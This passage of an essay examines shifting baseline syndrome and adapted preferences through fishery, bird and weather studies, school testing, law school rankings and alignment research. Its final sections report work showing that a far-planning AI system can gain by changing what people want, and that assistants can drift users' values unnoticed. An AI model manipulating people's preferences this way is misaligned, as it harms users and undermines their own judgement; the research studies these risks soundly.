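Zelli, Legatelois and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting baseline syndrome in the fishing community of Barcelona*, found the opposite. They interviewed fishers about six commercially important species and compared the answers with biological data collected independently of the fishing fleet. They found no significant discrepancy and concluded that the syndrome was absent from this fishery. They did find differences in how fishers perceived the changes, which the researchers think could cause trouble later.

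Daily contact with the fish does not seem enough to explain this, although a fisher whose income depends on a species has good reason to notice when there is less of it. Fishers in Mexico and Brazil handled fish every day too, and *Fishers’ knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea* (2021) found shifted baselines among novices in another Mediterranean fishery. A novice can learn from daily contact how many fish there are now, but he needs somebody older, or a record, to learn how many there were before he started.

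Contact with nature may not teach people about it unless they pay attention. In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people in a new district of Harbin, China, and compared their beliefs about their surroundings with measurements. In most cases, direct interaction with nature did not improve people's understanding of it, but people who took an interest in local nature and spent longer on each visit did understand it better.

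The period researchers ask about probably matters at least as much as contact. If the scientific data start when most of today's fishers were already working, hardly any of them need to know about anything before their own careers, so old and young may agree. The choice of species could also matter, since it must be easier to notice that a familiar catch is shrinking than that an unfamiliar one is missing. The Barcelona fishers described fish that still had a commercial market, whereas the Mexican and Brazilian surveys included species that young fishers seldom saw.

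Small samples can also hide a real difference. Jones calculates that researchers who study people with a narrow range of ages or experience may need a sample up to 45 percent larger to have the same chance of finding an effect.

Sample size is less likely to explain another contrary result. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage or monitor birds in England. They asked each person how many birds of each of six species lived on their local reserve, what the highest number had been, and what number managers should aim for. Experienced and inexperienced people gave similar answers to all three questions. The differences were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger sample had made them statistically detectable. Bird managers probably have old counts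 to consult, so newcomers don't have to rely on colleagues' memories.

### Weather that people stop mentioning

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues studied a change that takes years rather than generations. They collected 2.18 billion geolocated Twitter posts from 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of words to identify posts about the weather and counted them by county and week. They then compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week of the year in 1981–1990.

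Since the 1980s, some counties had become warmer in some seasons, some had become cooler, and others had hardly changed. This let the researchers see whether people who had already been through several unusual winters said less about the next one. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

People posted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than it used to be, or when a hot and humid week was hotter. This effect faded as the unusual temperatures recurred. Once a county had been unusually cold at that time of year for more than five years in a row, people no longer found it worth mentioning. Posts about heat declined even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

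Moore and colleagues then worked out which past years people seemed to be comparing the present with. If T(y) is the temperature in year y, the reference level is

B(y) = w₂T(y − 2) + w₃T(y − 3) + … + w₈T(y − 8),

where the weights w add up to 1. The weather of two to eight years ago sets the standard, and the years nearest the present, two to four years back, count for most.

Suppose a county warms steadily by 0.05 degrees a year. If the years that set the reference level counted equally, that level would trail the temperature by five years on average. Each year would then seem only 0.25 degrees too warm, even after a century, when the county was five degrees hotter. The felt-lack model's limit, v/a, is also 0.25 degrees if a is 0.2, the rate invented for the treeless city. The real rate for weather is probably a little faster, because recent years count for more.

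Moore and colleagues applied their own weights to forty simulations of a century of high emissions. In 26 percent of the simulated years, temperatures fell below the shifting reference level, so people would find the weather cooler than they expected even as the country grew much hotter.

To check whether people had stopped commenting because the weather no longer bothered them, the researchers scored the mood of all posts that did not mention the weather, using two standard measures of positive and negative language. Mood was worse in the same cold and hot weeks that had first made people comment. It showed no sign of recovering after five to ten years of such temperatures, long after people had stopped talking about them.

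People can evidently stop mentioning a harm they still suffer. A lack has to be reported before it can lead to an amendment, and they don't report it, perhaps because the hot weather no longer seems new. An official who relied on complaints would wrongly conclude that residents had got used to the heat.

The study is limited because Twitter users are not typical Americans and the researchers compared counties rather than following individuals. Someone who no longer posts about hot summers may still know how cool they used to be, and would say so if asked. Moore and colleagues also point out that people may be slower to accept storms, droughts and floods as normal than a change in average temperature. Anyone who is too hot can feel it, but the grandson in the treeless city may not feel anything he could trace to the lack of trees.

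### Not knowing and not wanting

Not knowing that something has declined is different from not wanting it back, and most research on shifting baselines measures only whether people know. A young fisher who thinks sharks are naturally rare may still be delighted to catch one, while a resident of a treeless city who finds woods on an old map may care no more about them than about the tanneries on the same map.

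In The Solutions Journal, Pauly suggests that Americans who don't know that large herds of animals were once common outside Alaska might not miss them, and might be suspicious of plans to bring them back. The bird survey gives this some support, because older people were more likely than younger ones to see a greater need to conserve three declining species. They may have wanted the birds back because they remembered them, but they may also have cared more about birds in general.

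In north-central Arizona, people have kept fire out of the pine forests for about a century, and the trees have grown much denser. In *Shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston describe how Ostergren and colleagues surveyed residents about restoring the forest with thinning and controlled burns. People who lived near the forest were less likely to support this. Ostergren and colleagues suspected that these residents were used to dense forest and could hardly see a thinned one as healthy. Perhaps they also disliked the idea of fires near their houses.

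Jones describes a Scottish case that runs over a longer period. Local people passionately opposed a plan to turn moorland back into woodland, but a generation later residents stopped the trees from being harvested because they had come to value the wood. If the planners of the treeless city replanted its trees, their grandchildren might defend them in the same way. But the earlier generation had defended the moor just as firmly, so planners can't tell from local loyalty whether the moor or the wood is better for people.

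In *Extinction of experience* (2016), the ecologists Masashi Soga and Kevin Gaston develop Robert Pyle's idea that people who seldom spend time in nature stop caring about it and protecting it. They call the result "a cycle of disaffection towards nature". They attribute the decline in contact partly to people having fewer natural places nearby and partly to their no longer caring to visit them, now that they have television and the internet. Simulations have produced this cycle, but only because their rules made attachment fade without contact.

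The claim needs evidence that contact with nature is declining and that the decline weakens people's wish for it. A systematic review by Victor Cazalis and colleagues found only 18 studies that had measured trends in people's contact with nature. Jones cites work by Novotný and colleagues suggesting that young people are in contact with nature as often as earlier generations were, although their connection to it is weaker. Contact may well have declined in many places, but 18 studies are a small basis for a claim about most of humanity.

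The second point is hard to settle because people who like nature seek it out. If people who seldom visit woods care little about them, either the lack of visits or the lack of interest could have come first. To tell which, researchers would have to follow the same people as their surroundings changed, much as the German panel followed people as they became poor.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | What it measures |
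|---|---|---|
| Gulf of California fishers | Species and sites that fishers named as depleted | Knowing |
| Jones and colleagues | Past and present numbers of birds; need for conservation | Knowing, and something close to wanting |
| Zelli and colleagues | Perceived changes in six species | Knowing |
| Jones, Turvey and Papworth | Past and present numbers of birds; target numbers | Knowing, and what people would aim for |
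| Moore and colleagues | Posts about weather; mood of other posts | Neither: remarking and mood |
| Arizona residents | Agreement with thinning and burning | Wanting |

Only the two bird studies recorded both what people believed about the past and what they wanted done now. Members of the public who remembered less also saw less need for action, while managers with different experience agreed on both the past and what to aim for. This fits the idea that knowing about a loss helps people keep wanting to undo it. But everyone in both studies could still see birds, so the findings may not apply to the grandson, who has never seen a tree.

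### What records can repair

Records help most when people don't know what has been lost. The Spanish expeditions to the Gulf of California in the early seventeenth century were looking for pearls. In *Past marine fauna of the Gulf of California*, Sáenz-Arroyo (2006) uses diaries from these voyages and other travellers' reports as evidence of what once lived there. The writers described the oyster banks they had come for, but also the great variety of other sea life. Travellers often write down whatever strikes them, unlike officials working from a list, so a diary can record a good that nobody was trying to measure.

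Official monitoring tends to start too late. According to Soga and Gaston, most schemes for monitoring wildlife in Europe began late in the twentieth century, when human pressure on nature had already reached more than half its present level. A conservation target based on such data can make a damaged state look like the natural one. Pauly gives the example of laws that require fish stocks to return to their level of twenty years earlier, when they were already depleted.

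Measurements can also be wrong. The world's fish catch has been falling since the late 1980s, but over-reporting by China long hid the decline. And officials may ignore the records they have. Written sources show that people were exploiting the Dogger Bank, in the North Sea, before the sixteenth century and that its fish declined over a long period. But the officials who set targets for protecting it used only present-day data.

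Good records will not make people want a thing back. Soga and Gaston concede that even very good evidence has not always persuaded people that the environment has changed, and add that no single past state is the correct one to restore. A map would prove to the grandson that his city once had woods, but he could reasonably ask why that matters. He might find a better answer in his great-grandmother's diary if it described what she did there and why she kept going back. The diary wouldn't settle whether woods were good for people, because she may have enjoyed them only for lack of anything else to do. It would at least give him a reason to go and stay near a wood.

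Planners could also copy the design of the weather study. Moore and colleagues had weather data going back to 1981, so they could connect people's bad mood with the temperature without anyone having to remember the 1980s or identify the cause of their mood. If the city had measured tree cover and residents' mood in each district from the beginning, researchers could have checked whether people became less happy where the trees went first, even after people stopped mentioning trees.

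A city can't measure everything, and its planners don't know what will matter later. They would benefit from keeping some records that aren't limited to a particular purpose, such as diaries, recorded conversations and ordinary photographs. For example, a photograph taken to show off a new tramline will also show the trees behind it.

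## Institutions and AI systems guided by a short list of aims

In the 2000s many American schools cut hours from science, history and art to spend more time on reading and mathematics. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, required states to test pupils in those two subjects and penalised schools whose scores did not rise fast enough. It did not require schools to cut other subjects. A school judged mainly on two sets of test scores is a small, real example of a world shaped for an incomplete list of goods, and it can show whether people notice what the list leaves out.

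### Reading and mathematics

The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 349 school districts. Since the No Child Left Behind Act took effect, 62 percent of districts had given elementary pupils more time for reading or mathematics, and 44 percent had also cut time from other subjects or breaks. These cuts averaged 145 minutes a week, about a third of the time previously given to those subjects and breaks. If the remaining districts cut nothing, the average cut across all districts was about 64 minutes a week.

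| Subject | Share of all districts that cut it | Minutes a week before, where cut | Minutes a week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social studies | 36% | 239 | 164 |
| Science | 28% | 226 | 152 |
| Art and music | 16% | 154 | 100 |
| Physical education | 9% | 115 | 75 |
| Recess | 20% | 184 | 144 |

People noticed these effects quickly. Davis (2006), in *Study: NCLB Leads to Cuts for Some Subjects*, covered a survey from the law's fourth year in which 71 percent of districts already reported cutting other subjects. The later figure of 44 percent may be lower because the questions differed. Also in the law's fourth year, according to *Initial Impacts of No Child Left Behind on Elementary Science Education*, state science supervisors discussed complaints from elementary teachers about losing science time. The Notebook's *NCLB taking a toll on arts and music education* told Philadelphia readers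 that 22 percent of districts had reduced music and art.

Some people thought the trade-off was right. The education researcher Sandra Stotsky asked in Education Week (2007), "If you can't read, what can you do?" Others denied there had been much of a trade-off. An Education Department spokeswoman told another Education Week writer (2007) that teaching time in the first four grades had grown by two hours a week over fifteen years. But that period ended in 2003–04, so most of the growth came before the act.

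Peter Levine, who studies civic education, tried to document the narrowing of the curriculum and found less than he expected. The complaints relied on people's impressions of what had changed, so he used surveys that teachers and students had answered at the time. He reports in *that narrow curriculum* that the narrowing was mostly in first grade, had begun before the act, and was just as marked in private schools, which the act did not cover. The Center on Education Policy's figures have a similar weakness to the complaints, because officials in 2006–07 had to say what schools had been doing five years earlier. People were probably right that some young children were getting less history and art, but they may have blamed the wrong cause.

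New teachers, who had known only the testing regime, were more likely than experienced teachers to offer art and social studies. Levine had expected them to teach the narrowest curriculum. The finding is evidence against the idea that teachers accept whatever they find on arrival as normal. New teachers had presumably been taught art and history themselves, and may have recently studied how to teach those subjects.

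The people who complained could draw on both memory and outside comparison. Adults remembered their own schooling, and The American Prospect (2007) reported that schools the act labelled as failing had cut other subjects the most, while schools with mostly white and better-off pupils kept more of them. None of these surveys can separate the two explanations. A third explanation may matter more than either. Science and music had teachers who belonged to associations that held meetings, while the treeless city has nobody whose job is to teach about the woods.

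The American Prospect article proposed testing social studies and science too, since schools teach what the state tests. It also suggested paying for research on how to teach reading through those subjects. This second approach would protect history teaching only as long as it helped to raise reading scores.

Congress replaced the act in December 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act. The old act had already required one measure besides test scores. For high schools this was the graduation rate, and for elementary schools it was a measure each state chose, which in many states was attendance. The new act kept the yearly reading and mathematics tests from third to eighth grade and added at least one indicator of school quality or student success. About three dozen states chose chronic absence, which is much like the attendance figures many had already used. Congress took nearly fourteen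 years to widen the measures, and the change did little for art or history in most states. The narrowing was only one of many complaints about the old act, so it doesn't fully explain why Congress replaced it.

### Law school rankings

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. It combined a few measures, including reputation, applicants' grades and test scores, and graduates' employment, into a single number. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder conducted more than 200 interviews with deans, other staff and students, and published their fullest account in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016).

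Administrators described moving scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. Admissions officers turned down people they would once have admitted, because a low score would pull down the school's median. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs, which left less time for advising students. Schools that existed to serve local people or groups with few lawyers got little credit for it.

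Most of the administrators knew what they were giving up. An admissions officer could see it in the file of the applicant she was rejecting. Many had also worked in law schools before the rankings became important, which probably helped them recognize the loss, and they could compare their own schools with one that had an unusual mission. Their preferences had not adapted, but they resigned themselves to the rankings because a school that fell a few places could lose applicants and its dean could lose her job.

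Law school administrators noticed within a few years what the rankings left out, and in the 1990s most deans signed a letter warning applicants not to rely on them. Little changed until November 2022, when Yale and then Harvard stopped supplying data. Yale's dean objected that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based aid. Yale was the most secure school in the country, having come first every year, so its complaint was hard to dismiss as a reaction to a poor ranking. Many other schools followed, and the magazine changed its formula in 2023, about three decades after administrators noticed the omissions.

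Most applicants, by contrast, had never known law schools without rankings, and Espeland and Sauder found that many believed the rankings showed which schools were actually better. An applicant who would have been happiest at a small school with a good legal clinic might never think to look for one.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the law schools as an example of what he calls value capture. His 2024 paper of that title describes a person whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming. An institution offers her a simpler version of them, usually a number, and she lets it guide her decisions without changing it. Someone may buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring about steps, or go to graduate school out of love for philosophy and end up caring about citations.

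Nguyen points out that before law school rankings existed, applicants had to ask themselves what they wanted from a school. A ranking gives them a ready-made answer. Nguyen compares this to buying values off the rack instead of having them tailored. Institutions need measures that mean the same thing to strangers in different places, so designers leave out whatever depends on local knowledge. The resulting ranking may be useful to a national magazine without matching what any particular student wants.

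His book *The Score* (2026) is about why scores make games enjoyable and so much of working life miserable. A player adopts a goal such as reaching the top of a climb, enjoys the struggle, and drops the goal when the game is over. She can also choose another game. People can't so easily drop a measure that decides their pay or their school's funding, and it affects them in more than one part of life.

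A captured person may stop caring about a good that is still within reach, whereas the fox gives up on grapes he can't get. The student who loved philosophy could still read Plato, but she now has a paper to finish. She has nothing to be frustrated about, and she may find her new aim exciting because she can see her progress. The fox would usually want the grapes again if someone gave them to him, but more free time might just help the student write more papers. Value capture also depends on an attractive substitute, which nobody offers the fox in Aesop's fable.

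Value capture is a further problem for deliberative revision. In the argument that revision could fail, a good declines first and people's wants follow, but value capture can reduce the wants first. In the felt-lack model, the reference level would then fall before the good did, so even a very fast loss might produce no complaint. If the treeless city had published a quality-of-life score based on its nine entries, residents might have stopped caring about the woods before the planners had them cut down.

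But Nguyen's argument is conceptual and depends on examples, so it doesn't show how often people are captured. The law school administrators mostly weren't captured. They disliked the number they were pursuing, so they could tell an interviewer what it left out. An institution that wants to learn what its measures leave out should probably ask people who merely comply with them before it asks people who believe in them.

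### What an AI system could learn from contented people

Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to or as they should, have noticed a similar problem. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection turns into "engagement" for a recommender system, daily users for the company and revenue for investors. They compare this to schools, where debate about raising test scores crowds out any shared aim of producing creative or well-rounded citizens. If a user comes to care less about her friends, a system that models only her preferences will represent her as wanting to scroll.

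Adaptation had entered the debate earlier, in Gabriel (2020). *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* compares several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, her revealed preferences (those her behaviour shows) and her interests. Gabriel objects to revealed preferences partly because people with few opportunities may have adapted by wanting less. A system that served those preferences would act on data shaped by entrenched discrimination. He adds that behaviour reveals preferences only about choices people really face, so a system could watch the grandson for years without seeing him choose or reject a wood.

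Gabriel thinks a system that served people's interests would avoid some of these problems. But he describes interests in terms of goods such as health, shelter, education and social relationships, so the system would again need a list. He favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse through a fair process. He notes that such principles could recognise that nature is valuable for its own sake, though a person would still have to bring this up. Gabriel explains well why contentment is poor evidence, but he doesn't offer a way to detect what contented people lack.

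In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject preferences as the target altogether. They conclude that asking what a person would want if she knew more works when people change their minds by learning. It doesn't settle what to do when people adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly concludes that when people's moral judgements shift over time, a designer has to know why before deciding which judgements to follow.

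Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding each system to standards that suit its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would not treat a person's values as already known, and would leave her room to explore. Such an assistant might suggest that the restless grandson try something he had never done. To suggest the woods, it would need information about them, and the people negotiating its role would need to consider such suggestions part of its job.

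They also want many AI systems with different standards, mainly because people's values differ. This variety could also make omissions easier to notice. If one city's system left out woods and another's left out music, someone who travelled between them might notice both omissions.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which record what people care about and why, and distinguish these values from passing tastes and addictions. If a user had once explained why she valued her friends, a system could compare that record with her present indifference, even if she never complained. It could not make that comparison for someone who had never had friends. Edelman and colleagues give examples of such models but don't test whether one would detect this kind of decline.

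### Whose preferences should count when preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the choice between old and new preferences explicit in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's state of mind determines how she scores whatever happens, and an AI system can change her state of mind as well as the world. They compare eight ways of adding up the scores.

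Invented numbers for the treeless city show how much the choice matters. Suppose people who love woods score the city at 10 a year with woods and 4 without. After five years without woods they adapt and score it at 12, because they enjoy the extra flats and clinics. A system has to decide whether to clear the woods at the start of a sixty-year plan.

| Which preferences score each year | Keep the woods | Clear them | System's choice |
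|---|---|---|---|
| Those people have that year | 60 × 10 = 600 | 5 × 4 + 55 × 12 = 680 | Clear |
| Those people have at the end | 600 | 60 × 12 = 720 | Clear |
| Those people had at the start | 600 | 60 × 4 = 240 | Keep |

The first rule seems the most natural because it is based on how people feel at the time. With these numbers, a system using it would clear the woods if it planned more than twenty years ahead, because the contented years would then outweigh the unhappy ones. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this: if people would be satisfied enough after changing, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them. Systems that plan only a short way ahead avoid some of these incentives but act on others, such as the incentive to show clickbait.

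Counting only people's first preferences saves the woods here, but it can lock people into views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule. A system may follow a plan only if every set of preferences that people could come to have ranks it at least as high as doing nothing:

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ.

EU_θ is the total score that someone in state of mind θ would expect. Clearing the woods fails this test because people who love woods score the plan at 240 and doing nothing at 600. Their scores still rule out the plan after everyone has adapted, so the rule works even if nobody complains. It also applies whether or not anyone meant to change what people want, because Carroll and colleagues count any departure from what would have happened without the system as influence.

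Suppose the city installs the system sixty years later, when the woods are gone. Residents score the treeless city at 12 and a replanted one, with fewer flats, at 8. The cautious rule forbids replanting, because these residents would do better if the system did nothing. The rule therefore protects the woods only if the system is installed while they are still standing. Carroll and colleagues recognise that the rule will often allow only inaction. They also assume that the system has access to every set of preferences people could have, including those of people who love woods, even if no such people remain in the city.

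### Limits on how far a system may shift people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is unrealistic to stop AI systems from influencing what people want, so they propose five limits on that influence. They call these limits "meta-preferences", which suggests people's preferences about their own preferences, but they chose the five themselves without asking people what limits they wanted.

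One of the five, bounded influence, could detect a loss that nobody reports. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences people have with the system and those they would have had under some baseline, such as no system at all. Kanwal and Tran require that

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

They describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far people's preferences may end up from the baseline. This makes it better at catching slow drift than a speed limit would be. If δ were 10 and a system lowered people's interest in woods by 1 point a year relative to the baseline, the system would have to stop after ten years. In the felt-lack model, a decline that slow never produced a complaint.

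But Δ includes a loss of interest in woods only if the system measures that interest, and a preference model can leave out a good just as a questionnaire can. The baseline can also drift. If schools, planners and other AI systems all worked from the same incomplete list, people would stop caring about woods with or without this system, and Δ would stay close to zero. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge part of this problem, saying that a baseline without intervention isn't enough where people's preferences already reflect harm such as discrimination or addiction.

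Their other limits would probably not catch the loss. One requires that people endorse how things went when they look back from their final preferences, which the grandson would do. Another forbids a system to make people's factual beliefs less accurate, but a man can know the history of the woods and not care. A third requires that a person's wants not conflict with their deeper values, and a thoroughly adapted person may have very little conflict. The last requires a system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. This could save a wood while residents disagreed about it, but if contented residents all gave the same answers, the system would have little uncertainty about what they wanted.

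Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose personal assistants learn their values and also influence them. In a simplified version, V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's model of them and E for the values that would suit her surroundings best:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V), dM/dt = λ(V − M).

The person moves towards her assistant's slightly outdated picture of her at rate α and towards her surroundings, E, at rate w. The assistant updates its picture at rate λ. If E moves at a steady speed v, she ends up behind it by (α + λ)v/(λw), while the assistant's picture ends up behind her by v/λ.

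With the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1, w = 0.05, v = 0.002), the user trails her surroundings by 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's influence. In the model, how much she uses the assistant depends only on the gap between the two of them. That gap is just 0.02, so she would keep using it more than 99 percent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap," in which the person sees that the assistant agrees with her and has no reason to suspect that both of them are out of date.

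So heavy use and satisfied users are poor evidence that nothing is wrong. The simulation would give the wrong result for woods, however, because it treats a fit with one's surroundings as success. The grandmother who still wants woods in a treeless city would count as maladapted, while her grandson would count as doing well. An assistant that kept reminding the city's residents what they used to value would lower the score in this model, but those reminders might be exactly what they needed. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims about which values people ought to have.

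### People who already rely on AI

In a four-week experiment reported in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The researchers measured how much contact people had with family and friends, which doesn't show how much contact they wanted.

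Other studies have found a loss of skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they started using AI. Hospital records showed the decline regardless of how the doctors felt.

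Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing an unnoticed loss in an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on an exam where nobody had it. The chatbot users didn't think they had learned any less. The researchers found the loss because they already knew that unaided mathematics was worth testing.

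None of these teams asked whether people still wanted what the AI had displaced. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, got some evidence about this by accident. Its trial of how much AI speeds up programmers required some tasks to be done without AI. In early 2026 it reported that some developers were refusing to take part, or holding back tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. They may have stopped enjoying programming without it, or they may just have disliked being slow.

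To tell these apart for human contact, researchers could follow users of AI companions for several years and regularly ask how many evenings a week they spend with friends and how many they would like to. If only the first number fell, users would still miss the company and could say so. If both fell, they would report having all the company they wanted. To test whether that was true, researchers could pay a random sample of them to spend evenings with other people for a few months, then ask again.
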